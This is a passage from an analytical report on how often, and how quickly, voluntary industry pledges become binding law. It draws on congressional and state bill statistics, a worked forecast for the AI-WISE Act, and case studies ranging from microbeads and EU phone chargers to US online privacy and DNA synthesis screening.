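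Public bodies created 36% of these programs, alliances of government, companies and nonprofits created 21%, and alliances of nonprofits and companies created 12%. Everyone else created the remaining 31% or so, which means most of the programs are not company pledges. About 30% of the programs publicly mention a mechanism for enforcement or implementation, such as a committee, an indicator or an internal procedure.

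Gutierrez and Marchant don't report how many programs later became law. In 2019 there would have been little to report, because about 90% of the programs dated from 2017 or later. By the end of 2026, those roughly 570 programs are all at least seven years old, so each has had its full five-year window. A researcher could now check a random sample of 100 for a matching statute in each program's home country. The work would be slow, and the hard part would be deciding what counts as a match. Many of the programs call for transparency in general terms, so a single transparency law might count as codifying dozens of them or none.

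The RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, asked instead whether voluntary schemes work. Its report *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), by McCarthy and Morling, covers 161 schemes on a wide range of issues, just over half of them in the EU and more than a quarter in the UK. British governments since 2010 had treated regulation as a last resort, to be tried only after alternatives such as voluntary schemes, but the charity found that nobody had systematically checked how well the alternatives performed.

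McCarthy and Morling scored each scheme as low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1) on three measures: whether it met its targets, how ambitious the targets were, and how many of the relevant firms took part. They then combined the scores both by averaging and by multiplying them. In the average, a high score on one measure can offset a low score on another, while a zero on any measure makes the product zero. A scheme with ambitious targets that its members met, but which hardly any firms joined, averages 0.67 and has a product of zero. The product is closer to what a legislator would care about.

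Of the voluntary schemes studied, 82% did poorly on at least one of three measures. Among the schemes with enough data on each measure, 64% missed most of their targets, 78% had set weak targets and 57% had low participation. The true share of schemes doing poorly may be higher than 82%, because fewer than a fifth had enough data to be assessed on all three measures.

The RSPB measured how well schemes performed, not how often they became law, and a scheme that failed could have led to a law, a weaker scheme or nothing. Among schemes that ran alongside other policies or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% scored medium or high on everything assessed, compared with 8% of the rest. This fits the bargaining models described earlier, and it means that a forecaster can't treat a pledge's good record as a sign that no law will follow. However, the 8% group includes schemes for which the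 RSPB had no information about threats or other policies. The RSPB also found its schemes through web searches for published assessments, which would miss pledges so minor that nobody evaluated them. It campaigns for environmental regulation, so it was not neutral.

Karnofsky has gathered several dozen case studies of standards meant to protect the public, including nuclear safety standards and the Basel III banking rules, and hopes to draw lessons from them for AI. He paid for most of the studies. Others came from volunteers or from people adapting earlier work.

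Such a collection can show how a standard spread, who resisted it and what made it enforceable. It can't show how often voluntary standards become law, because contributors would choose well-known standards, and there is no list of the others they might have picked. The call for cases also included standards that governments had imposed by regulation, so some were never voluntary.

### Bills in Congress and the states

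Anyone can calculate the overall rate for bills, at least, because Congress numbers its bills and laws in sequence. In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), members introduced more than 16,000 bills and 274 became law, a rate of about 1.7%. The 117th Congress passed 362 laws from roughly 15,000 bills, and the 116th passed 344 from roughly 14,000, or about 2.4% each. The common saying that 2% of bills pass is a reasonable summary.

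According to GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, 15% of bills got past committee in 2013–2015 and about 3% became law, so a bill that cleared committee had roughly a one-in-five chance of becoming law. At that rate, about two of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees in the summer of 2026 would become law. The rate is probably lower now, because Congress has passed a smaller share of its bills since 2015.

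Few AI bills in Congress seem to become law, as with other bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, lists a single enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The law firm selects which bills to track, so its list can't be used to calculate the exact percentage that become law.

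State legislatures pass a larger share of the bills they consider, but governors can still veto them. In 2025 California's governor signed 794 bills and vetoed 123, or about 13% of those that had passed both chambers.

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted that year, which is under 10% of the number introduced and several times the rate in Congress. Most cover narrower matters than the safety of frontier models, such as deepfakes or state agencies' use of AI. Very few put safety duties on frontier developers, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do.

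### Why "2% of bills pass" is the wrong rate for a subject

Those state figures give two different base rates. Fewer than one in ten AI bills became law, but 38 of the 50 states (76%) enacted at least one measure. A forecast of 10% for a given state passing any AI measure in 2025, based on the rate for bills, would have been far too low.

The main reason for the gap is that bills on the same subject duplicate one another. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had a House version, H.R. 633, and a Senate version, S. 146. Congress needed to enact only one of them, so a count of bills shows one success and one failure even though the Act's supporters got the law they wanted. A member may also reintroduce the same text in every Congress, adding a failure each time until it passes.

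Suppose members of Congress introduce 400 bills, 40 on each of ten subjects, and eight become law. The rate per bill is 2%. If the eight laws cover six of the subjects, the rate per subject is 60%. Only the rate per subject estimates the chance that Congress will pass anything on a given subject.

Simple counts also leave out measures that pass as part of larger bills. Congress often inserts the text of a small measure into a bill it has to pass, such as the annual defense authorization. The original bill then never leaves committee and is counted as dead, although its contents are law. A duty on AI developers could be enacted this way, as a few pages in a long bill about something else. Resolution criteria that name a bill by its number would miss it.

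Bills in Congress don't have independent chances of passing, because they all face the same crowded calendar, committee chairs and president. For 40 bills with a 2% chance each, the probability that at least one passes is 55% if their chances are independent, but only 2% if a single obstacle determines whether they all pass or all fail. The real probability lies between these limits, and the number of bills alone does little to narrow it down.

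Congresses are a better reference class than bills. The forecaster counts how many of the last ten passed a law on the subject. This gives few cases, and the result depends on how broadly the subject is defined. If the subject is "AI", the 119th Congress (2025–2026) already counts because it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A question about safety duties on frontier developers needs a much narrower class.

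### One bill through the stages: H.R. 5784

Forecasters can also update a rate as a bill moves. H.R. 5784, the AI-WISE Act, is an example whose progress is easy to track, though it would not codify any safety pledge because it puts no duty on AI developers. It would amend the Small Business Act to help small firms critically evaluate AI tools.

Representative Hillary Scholten introduced the Artificial Intelligence Wisdom for Innovative Small Enterprises Act on October 17, 2025. The House Small Business Committee approved it 27 to 0 a month later, according to wtfvote.us. The Congressional Record shows that the House then took it up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure for bills with broad support that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. It passed by voice vote on January 20, 2026, according to the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor. The Senate received it on January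 26 and referred it to its own small business committee.

535.fyi's *H.R. 5784 — AI–WISE Act* (2026) put the bill's chance of becoming law at 12% on June 6. That is about six times the rate for bills in general, which shows how much passing one chamber improves a bill's chances. The estimate is still low for a bill that nobody in committee had opposed.

If the bill reached the Senate floor, the forecasting model projected 71 votes in favor out of 100 and gave it a 92% chance of a simple majority. Most contested bills in the Senate need 60 votes to end debate, and the model put the chance of reaching that number at 69%. That chance was not higher because the vote projection was uncertain, with a 90% interval of 43 to 97 votes.

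The missing factor is the chance that the Senate would take up the bill at all. 535.fyi does not give it separately, but the other figures imply it. If the president would almost certainly sign, then

chance of reaching the floor × 0.69 = 0.12

and the chance of reaching the floor is about 17%. So the model expected the bill to fail mainly through neglect. Raising the chance of 60 votes from 69% to 100% would lift the forecast only to 17%, while a scheduled vote would lift it to 69%. Someone following this bill should have watched the Senate calendar and paid little attention to statements of support.

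The vote estimate looks too pessimistic. The Senate passes many uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, which requires neither a recorded vote nor 60 supporters, and a bill with this history would be a likely candidate. The published forecast includes branches for ordinary passage (81%) and for a conference between the two chambers (19%), but not for unanimous consent. The true chance might therefore be somewhat higher than 12%, though a single senator can block a unanimous consent request by objecting.

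H.R. 5784 had not advanced by mid-June, when wtfvote.us still listed the January referral as its latest action. It was also not among the enacted laws on Steptoe's August 3 list, but this is only weak evidence because the list is so selective. Unfinished bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. On this evidence, the bill is a censored case because it had stalled in the Senate but could still become law.

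If the bill lapses, the 12% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.014, and a forecaster who had ignored the House vote and stayed at 2% would have a better score of 0.0004. If the bill becomes law, the scores will be 0.77 and 0.96, and the 12% forecast will have the better one. One bill isn't enough to show which method is right. That would take a large set of bills that had passed one chamber. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 12 in every 100 bills given a 12% probability should become law.

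Three related bills illustrate the duplication problem. Under H.R. 5764, described in The Lobby News' *AI for Main Street Act*, federally supported Small Business Development Centers would help small firms evaluate and use AI. It was introduced, passed by the House and referred to the Senate on the same dates as H.R. 5784. A third bill, described in The Lobby News' *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act*, passed the House on February 23 and went to the Senate Commerce Committee. If each bill had a 12% chance of passing and they were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 32%. They are not independent, and the Senate might well merge them or put all three into a larger package. A question about "a law to help small businesses use AI" therefore deserves a probability higher than 12%, even though each bill alone might not.

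### How long it takes

In the European Union, where the Commission proposes a law and the Parliament and the Council of member governments have to agree on it, proposals fail less often, and the uncertainty is more about how long they take. For laws agreed at first reading, the quickest route, the average in the Parliament's 2014–2019 term was about 18 months from proposal to signature. Contested laws on technology have taken much longer. The General Data Protection Regulation took 51 months, from January 2012 to April 2016, and applied only from May 2018. The AI Act took 38 months, from April 2021 to June 2024. A routine proposal therefore has about an even chance, perhaps better, of being signed within two years, while one that companies and governments are fighting over has a poor chance.

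A second wait often follows enactment, because the statute leaves the details to an agency or ministry. The breast-milk code also provides evidence on this wait, since WHO and UNICEF list both the statutes and the rules made under them. Eight countries have a statute that clearly matches a set of these rules.

| Country | Statute | Implementing rules | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 1994 | 1995 | 1 |
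| Dominican Republic | 1995 | 1996 | 1 |
| India | 1992 | 1993 | 1 |
| Nepal | 1992 | 1994 | 2 |
| Guatemala | 1983 | 1987 | 4 |
| Kenya | 2012 | 2021 | 9 |
| Iran | 1995 | 2010 | 15 |
| Panama | 1995 | 2012 | 17 |

The median lag is three years, but the average is more than six because a few governments waited a decade or longer to issue their rules. The table is biased toward short lags because it omits countries that never issued their rules. It may also overstate a few lags where the listed rules replaced earlier ones. The EU had a similar lag. It adopted its regulation on infant foods in 2013, and the Commission issued the detailed requirements for formula in September 2015.

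US agencies are not reliably faster, even under a legal deadline. The Food Safety Modernization Act, signed in January 2011, gave the Food and Drug Administration 18 months to issue rules on how food manufacturers must prevent contamination. The agency published the final rules in September 2015, after 56 months and a lawsuit over the delay. If a law on AI audits left the standards to the Commerce Department, they could easily be delayed too, and forecasting questions about the law's enactment and the first binding audit standard might resolve years apart.

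## Pledges in other industries that became law, and how long it took

Seven cases from other industries show how long it can take for a promise to become a binding duty on companies. Five began with company promises or a voluntary code, on plastic microbeads, connected devices, emergency braking, phone chargers and carbon dioxide from cars. In the other two, on Norwegian company boards and German supply chains, the government set a target and said it would impose a legal duty if companies missed it.

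All seven pledges were chosen because a law followed, so they show how long the change took but not how often it happens. Pledges on US online privacy and gene synthesis screening, for example, are left out because no comparable law followed.

### Plastic microbeads

Microbeads are tiny plastic particles that manufacturers once added to face scrubs and toothpaste. They pass through wastewater treatment into rivers and lakes. In December 2012 Unilever promised to stop using them by 2015, and other large cosmetics companies soon made similar promises. Some companies then removed the beads voluntarily, and nine states banned them (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

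Illinois passed the first microbead ban in June 2014. UL's *President Obama Signs Law Microbead-Free Waters Act 2015* (2016) lists the other eight states with bans as California, Colorado, Connecticut, Indiana, Maine, Maryland, New Jersey and Wisconsin. The state laws had different dates and definitions of plastic. California's also covered plastics sold as biodegradable, which some other states allowed. A company selling the same toothpaste nationwide would have had to follow the strictest law or make several versions.

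The U.S. House then passed a federal ban on December 7, 2015, the Senate passed it on December 18, and the president signed it on December 28. The *Microbead-Free Waters Act of 2015* prohibits companies from making rinse-off cosmetics with added plastic beads starting in July 2017 and from shipping them for sale starting in July 2018. Products that are also nonprescription drugs got an extra year for each step. The Act also bars states from keeping any restriction on these products that isn't identical to the federal one.

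The law required roughly what companies had already promised, but it also applied to companies that had promised nothing. It covers only solid plastic particles under five millimeters that are meant to scrub or clean the body, so plastic in makeup that stays on the skin is still legal. The law was a good deal for companies that were already removing the ingredient, because their competitors had to remove it too and one rule replaced nine state laws.

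### The UK code for connected devices

On October 14, 2018, the British government published thirteen guidelines for the security of internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras, smart speakers and toys. The government's digital department, DCMS, wrote them with the National Cyber Security Centre after talking to industry, consumer groups and academics, according to its *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* (2018). As a voluntary code written by government, it was more like the breast-milk code than a promise drafted by industry. Few companies signed up publicly at first. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *UK government gains support from HP and Centrica* names two, HP and Centrica Hive, and quotes the responsible minister calling their pledges "a welcome first step" and urging other manufacturers to follow.

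The UK government opened a consultation on regulation in May 2019, only seven months after publishing the code, according to its *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things*. It asked for views on more detailed proposals between July and September 2020. In April 2021 a minister told Parliament that poor security practices "remain commonplace" in many cases despite the code and new industry standards.

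The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act became law on December 6, 2022, and its duties took effect on April 29, 2024, according to FM Business Daily's *With the PSTI Act 2022 coming into force in April 2024* (2024). In between, ministers had to write the security requirements, which they signed on September 14, 2023, according to techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*. Manufacturers therefore had the final text for seven and a half months before the duties took effect.

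Only three of the thirteen guidelines became binding. The UK government's *Regulations* guidance describes the legal requirements as based on the code's top three principles. Manufacturers may not ship products with a universal default password, and they must publish a way to report security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The third requirement is weaker than the original guideline, which asked companies to keep software updated, because a manufacturer can comply by announcing a short support period. Unlike the code, however, the law has penalties of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

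This is partial codification, after about four years. A researcher who requires the whole code would still be waiting.

### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash and brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make it standard on nearly all new cars by September 1, 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans three years later. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, negotiated the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016) estimated that the pledge would make the technology standard three years sooner than a formal rule would.

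IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) shows that all twenty automakers met the pledge, some of them only in the final year. In that year, General Motors raised the share of its light vehicles with autobrake from 73% to 98%, and Porsche went from 70% to 96%. General Motors had autobrake on just 6% of its heavier vehicles, which had a later deadline.

Congress legislated before the deadline. The infrastructure act of November 15, 2021, ordered the Department of Transportation to require the technology on all new passenger vehicles. The carmakers were on track to keep their promise at the time, so a broken promise can't explain the law.

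The companies' pledge was weak. To meet it, a system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. In the May 2024 rule that carried out the order, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 already had some form of the system, so the rule was mainly meant to make it work better. It requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives a year.

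*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how carmakers that had accepted the voluntary low-speed commitment fought the binding rule, which covered higher speeds. The industry's main association and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. The agency changed little, and the association sued on January 17, 2025. Three days later the new Trump administration told agencies to review recent rules, and in February the court put the case on hold at the government's request.

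Most carmakers still have until September 1, 2029, to meet the automatic emergency braking mandate, but on November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. In 2024 the agency had argued that the technology was ready because many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided collisions in its tests. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* now reports that 2025 models have trouble at high speed and in low light. The delay is not yet final, because the public has 60 days to comment once the proposal is published.

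The 2016 estimate of a three-year advantage looks low, because the pledge put basic systems into nearly all new cars by 2023 and the rule will not bind before 2029. However, nobody knows when NHTSA would have written a rule without the pledge. A weaker rule that only matched the pledge might have come much sooner.

NHTSA is often late even when Congress gives it a deadline. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had finished six, all after their legal deadlines. The braking rule was fairly quick by comparison, taking 30 months from the statute. This case was so slow because the rule then gave carmakers five years to comply.

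### Phone chargers in the EU

In June 2009, the major phone manufacturers signed a memorandum with the European Commission on harmonizing chargers for data-enabled phones, according to European Sources Online. They chose the micro-USB plug, though a company could keep its own socket if an adapter was available. The European Commission's *A common charger for electronic devices* (2022) credits the voluntary approach with cutting the number of charger types from 30 to 3, but one of those three was Apple's own connector, which the company did not want to give up.

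A first legal step came in 2014, the year the memorandum expired. A directive on radio equipment listed compatibility with common chargers among its essential requirements, according to the recitals of the charger law that the European Union adopted in 2022. But the 2014 directive did not specify a plug, and no company had to change a product because of it. Industry and the Commission then tried and failed to agree on a new voluntary deal.

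The Commission proposed a law in September 2021, more than twelve years after the memorandum. EUbusiness' *Common charger for European mobile devices set for 2024* (2022) reports that Parliament approved it in October 2022. The EU adopted the directive on November 23, 2022, 14 months after the proposal. The directive's requirements began to apply to phones, tablets and cameras at the end of 2024 and to laptops in spring 2026.

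The law is much broader than the pledge. It also covers headphones, e-readers, keyboards, portable speakers and other devices, requires the socket itself to be USB-C, and obliges sellers to offer devices without a charger. If the EU had codified the memorandum in 2010, it would have mandated the memorandum's plug, micro-USB, shortly before the industry moved to a better one. This supports trying voluntary commitments first, though it hardly justifies a twelve-year wait.

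A researcher could reasonably date this case to the 2014 directive, which would cut the lag to enactment from 161 months to 58. The later date is better for most forecasting questions because no legislature required a particular charger before then.

### Laws tied to a test announced in advance

Sometimes a government states what companies must achieve, by when, and what it will do if they fail. This is unusually helpful to forecasters, who can split the question into two easier ones: whether the companies will meet the target, and whether the government will carry out its threat. Three of the seven cases had such a target, each backed by a threat of different strength.

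The European carmakers' agreement had the weakest threat of legislation behind it. In July 1998 their association, ACEA, promised to cut average carbon dioxide emissions from new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) added that the Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress toward it. But the Commission would also have to be satisfied that the failure was not due to factors outside the industry's control. The European Parliament and member governments, which would have to agree to any law, had not promised to pass one.

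The agreement set an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. ACEA's members beat it, with an average of 163.7. But they had been cutting emissions by only about 2.2 grams a year since 2000, and reaching 140 by 2008 would now require cuts of 4.7 grams a year. They were far behind despite meeting the interim target. The campaign group Transport & Environment argues in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that failure was quite clear by 2006 and that this prompted the binding targets.

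In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law, without waiting for 2008. Its stated reason differed slightly from the one in the 1999 text. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), the carmakers had made progress toward 140 grams, but the EU would miss its own goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures. The EU adopted the regulation on April 23, 2009. Nine months later, in January 2010, the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) gave the official figure that was supposed to trigger the law, an ACEA average of 153.3 grams for 2008.

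The threat of a law may have reduced car emissions more than the voluntary pledge did. Average CO2 emissions from ACEA carmakers' new cars fell by 5.6 grams per kilometre in the four years to 2007, then by 4.8 grams in 2008 alone. Transport & Environment attributes that year's fuel-saving models to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes in several countries, and it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

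The regulation set an average of 130 grams, which was stricter than the pledge but applied several years later, with a phase-in from 2012 to 2015. It also replaced the industry's collective target with one for each manufacturer, adjusted for the weight of its cars, so a company that left most of the reductions to its rivals and missed its own target would have to pay. From 2015 to 2018, a manufacturer that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by 5 grams would have owed €235 million, or €235 per car (€5, €15 and €25 for the first three grams and €95 for each of the other two). From 2019 every gram cost €95, and the same excess would have cost €475 million.

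Norway's threat was the strongest because its parliament passed the law before the deadline for voluntary compliance. In March 2002 the government announced that at least 40% of the seats on the boards of public limited companies should go to each sex. Parliament passed the quota in December 2003, when women held about 9% of these seats. For privately owned companies, the quota would take effect only if they had not reached the target voluntarily by July 2005. They did not, so the government brought it into force on January 1, 2006, and gave existing companies two years to comply. A court could dissolve a company that still refused.

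By 2008 women held about 40% of the seats, though some companies had avoided the quota by changing to a legal form it did not cover. The companies had never made a collective promise, so this was a voluntary target rather than a pledge in the strict sense. The case is still useful because, once parliament had voted, the companies' failure to meet the target was enough to bring the duty into force without another vote.

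Germany's national action plan of December 2016 set a goal that by 2020 at least half of companies with more than 500 employees would check for human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. In 2018 the parties forming a new government agreed to legislate if voluntary action proved insufficient. This political promise by a majority coalition was stronger than the Commission's stated intention but weaker than a statute.

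The German government's monitoring in 2020 found that between 13% and 17% of the companies met the requirements, far short of the target. The coalition still had to negotiate over liability, company size and how far down the supply chain the duties should reach. Parliament passed the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act in June 2021, and it became law in July. It took effect on January 1, 2023, for companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany and a year later for those with at least 1,000.

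The law is tougher than the plan for the companies it covers, with fines that can reach 2% of worldwide turnover for the largest. But it leaves out companies with 500 to 1,000 employees, which the plan had included. It also limits most duties to a company's own operations and direct suppliers. Those duties extend to indirect suppliers only when the company has concrete signs of a problem.

Germany moved to weaken its supply chain law less than three years after it took effect. The parties that formed a government in 2025 agreed to replace the law with one based on the EU's supply chain directive. That September the cabinet approved a bill to abolish the reporting duty retroactively and keep fines only for serious violations, while leaving the basic duties of care in place. In December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to restrict the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion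 in turnover. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a law will keep its original content.

Suppose a government announces a test that companies have an 80% chance of failing. If they fail, a law has a 70% chance of passing, and if they succeed, 5%. The overall chance of a law is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 57%. With a Norwegian-style statute already in place, the 70% rises to nearly 100% and the overall chance to about 81%. In both cases, early data on compliance should change the forecast a lot. If a first survey makes failure almost certain, as in Germany, most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the government will legislate.

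### The seven time lags

In the table, entry into force means the month when the main duty first binds companies. For example, the EU's car regulation formally entered into force in June 2009, but manufacturers had no target to meet until 2012. Lags are counted in calendar months from the pledge, code or announced target.

| Case | Start | Enactment | Entry into force | Months to enactment | Months to entry into force |
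|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian boards | March 2002 | December 2003 | January 2006 | 21 | 46 |
| US microbeads | December 2012 | December 2015 | July 2017 | 36 | 55 |
| UK connected devices | October 2018 | December 2022 | April 2024 | 50 | 66 |
| German supply chains | December 2016 | July 2021 | January 2023 | 55 | 73 |
| US emergency braking | March 2016 | November 2021 | September 2029 (scheduled) | 68 | 162 |
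| EU car emissions | July 1998 | April 2009 | January 2012 | 129 | 162 |
| EU phone chargers | June 2009 | November 2022 | December 2024 | 161 | 186 |
| **Median** | | | | **55** | **73** |

The median case took a little over four and a half years to be enacted and just over six years (73 months) to become binding. The binding date in the braking case is not yet settled. If NHTSA's proposal becomes final, the lag in that case will rise from 162 months to 186, but the median will not change.

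Changing the sample has a much larger effect. Excluding Norway and Germany, where the government set the target, raises the median to 68 months for enactment and 162 months for entry into force. The median for entry into force more than doubles because no case lies between 73 and 162 months. With so few cases, the range is more informative than the median. Enactment took from under two years to more than thirteen.

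Most of the variation in how long pledges took to become binding came before the legislature voted. In six of the seven cases, the duty took effect between 16 and 33 months after enactment. The exception is emergency braking, which took 94 months; Congress left the standard to an agency, and the agency then gave the industry five years. Once a legislature has passed a law that sets its own dates, forecasters can predict fairly well when it will take effect, as long as nobody amends it. Before a law passes, the pledge's age alone is of little use in forecasting that date.

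These lags probably understate how long new pledges will take to become law. The table includes a pledge from 2016 or 2018 only if a law followed within eight to ten years, so it leaves out any that will take longer. Only the older cases had time to show a lag of more than a decade, and two of them did.

Four of the seven laws passed within five years. To estimate the chance that a new pledge becomes law in that time, a forecaster has to multiply that share by a separate estimate of the probability that a law will ever pass. If that probability is 30% and the lags in the table are typical, the chance is 0.3 × 4/7, or about 17%.

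### What the quick cases shared

The four quickest laws required changes that were cheap for companies, at least compared with redesigning an engine. Cosmetics makers could replace plastic beads with salt or ground nutshells. Device makers could give each product its own password. Companies could fill a board seat with a different person at little cost, though existing directors had reasons to object. The German duties were more expensive, which may help explain why the coalition narrowed them. Carmakers needed years of engineering to cut emissions or make cars brake reliably at 62 mph.

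The charger pledge took the longest to become law, and cost does not explain the delay. Most manufacturers could change a socket without much trouble, and most did, but one very large company that sold its own connector and accessories resisted. A pledge that nearly solves a problem can also leave the rest in place for a long time by weakening the case for a law. This happened with chargers, since each year there were fewer incompatible ones to complain about.

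Differing state laws probably sped up only one of the seven cases, microbeads. They gave companies a reason to want a federal law, and Congress passed one that overrode the state laws. This fits the argument that a company already keeping a promise may support a law that requires the same thing. The braking case shows the limit of that support, since the industry had voluntarily accepted one standard but went to court when the government set a much higher one.

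Visible failure helped turn pledges into law in Britain, Norway and Germany, where officials could point to companies that had not acted. Carmakers also failed to meet their emissions pledge, but this took much longer to become clear because they had given themselves ten years. Pledges that were working also led to laws. The braking pledge was on course and the voluntary charger agreement had removed most of the incompatible types, yet both were followed by laws stricter than the pledge.

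The pledge's own deadline may be a better guide to timing than any of these features. Six of the seven pledges had one. In five of those cases, the law was enacted within 20 months before or after the deadline, while the sixth, the charger law, came much later. A deadline gives officials an occasion to review a promise and advocates a date to organize around. But this pattern comes from seven chosen cases, so it needs testing on others. At least one of the five matches may be a coincidence, because Congress put the braking requirement into a large infrastructure bill whose timing had nothing to do with the carmakers' promise.

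## Pledges that no law followed, and laws that lapsed

Four other pledges turned out differently from the seven whose time lags appear above. US internet companies promised in the 1990s to protect people's privacy, and DNA manufacturers promised in 2009 to check orders for dangerous sequences, but Congress has passed no general law on either subject. Chemical companies promised to secure their plants, and a law followed but later expired. Video game companies promised to rate their games, and a senator who had threatened them with a law later praised how well they did it.

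A general statute here means a national law that covers a whole industry, not only some of its customers or users. A pledge's time at risk is the period in which a legislature could have passed such a law but had not yet.

### Online privacy in the United States

In the late 1990s, few US laws limited what commercial websites could do with visitors' personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, encouraged companies to regulate themselves. In June 1998, companies and trade groups launched the Online Privacy Alliance, whose members promised to follow common guidelines. Other groups ran seal programs, which let a website display a badge if it followed certain practices and accepted monitoring.

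The FTC judged the results by four principles. A site should tell visitors what it collects, give them a choice about other uses, let them see and correct their information, and keep it secure. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reports that sites adopted these principles slowly. In 1998, 92% of sites in a random sample collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about their practices. A 1999 survey of busy sites found many more disclosures, but only 10% touched on all four principles. Most commissioners recommended giving the industry more time. By early 2000, 88% of sampled sites had some privacy disclosure, but only 20% of those collecting personal information at least partly followed all four principles, and about 8% displayed a seal.

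The FTC then voted 3 to 2 to approve a report asking Congress for a law covering all consumer-oriented commercial websites. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to the sudden change of approach. Both dissenters pointed to recent improvements, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*. The share of sites meeting all four principles had roughly doubled in a year (though the surveys sampled different sites), but four in five still fell short.

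Congress has never passed that law, though one bill came fairly close. *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (Kerry, 2026) recounts how a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2 in July 2022. Speaker Nancy Pelosi declined to bring it to the floor because California leaders objected that it would override parts of their state's law. A successor bill collapsed in 2024. It lost much of its Democratic support when its Republican sponsor dropped a civil rights provision to satisfy other Republicans, and Republican leaders opposed it anyway.

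In April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which would override almost all state privacy laws. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (*SECURE Data Act*) call it the first major federal consumer privacy bill in years. A House subcommittee split along party lines over the bill in June (StateScoop, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan told Quinlan (*Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026) that a comprehensive law had a "vanishingly small" chance of passing by the end of the year. By December 2026 the time at risk had reached 28 and a half years.

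Protections for children are a partial exception. The FTC asked for a children's privacy law in 1998, and Congress passed one that October. In June 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 for a broader package on children's safety online, but without a duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee advanced a different version in August (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). The chambers would have to agree on one text before the Congress ends in early January.

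States are the other exception. Byte Back (2026) counts 24 comprehensive state privacy laws, four of them enacted in 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026) counted 21 when only two of those four had passed, so its total would now be 23. The two counts probably differ over Florida, whose law mostly covers very large companies.

The lag depends heavily on which of these laws counts. If the children's law is enough, Congress codified part of the pledge in four months, faster than in any of the seven cases. If one state's general law is enough, the lag is 20 years, because California passed its law in June 2018. If only a general federal law counts, the case is censored, because Congress has not passed one.

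State laws helped bring about the federal ban on microbeads, but they have become an obstacle to a federal privacy law. The microbead ban was about as strict as the state bans it replaced, so the states gave up little. A federal privacy law could take away protections that Californians already have, and California has the largest delegation in the House. Kerry expects resistance to grow as more states pass privacy laws. Forecasters should therefore check whether a federal bill would weaken existing state laws before treating those laws as a reason to raise the probability that it passes.

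Privacy promises did gain some legal force without a new statute, because the FTC could bring a case for deceiving consumers against a company that broke its published privacy policy. The SECURE Data Act would go further by letting independent organizations write codes of conduct. Following a code that the Commerce Department had approved would be a legally recognized way to comply.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

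Synthetic DNA companies build custom sequences and ship them to laboratories. In 2002 researchers showed that they could make poliovirus from such sequences, so a customer might order the parts of a dangerous virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups developed software to screen orders and manufacturers formed consortia to use it. In November 2009 one of these, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, published a common protocol for checking sequences and customers. The US government followed with guidance in 2010, but only as a voluntary "best practice".

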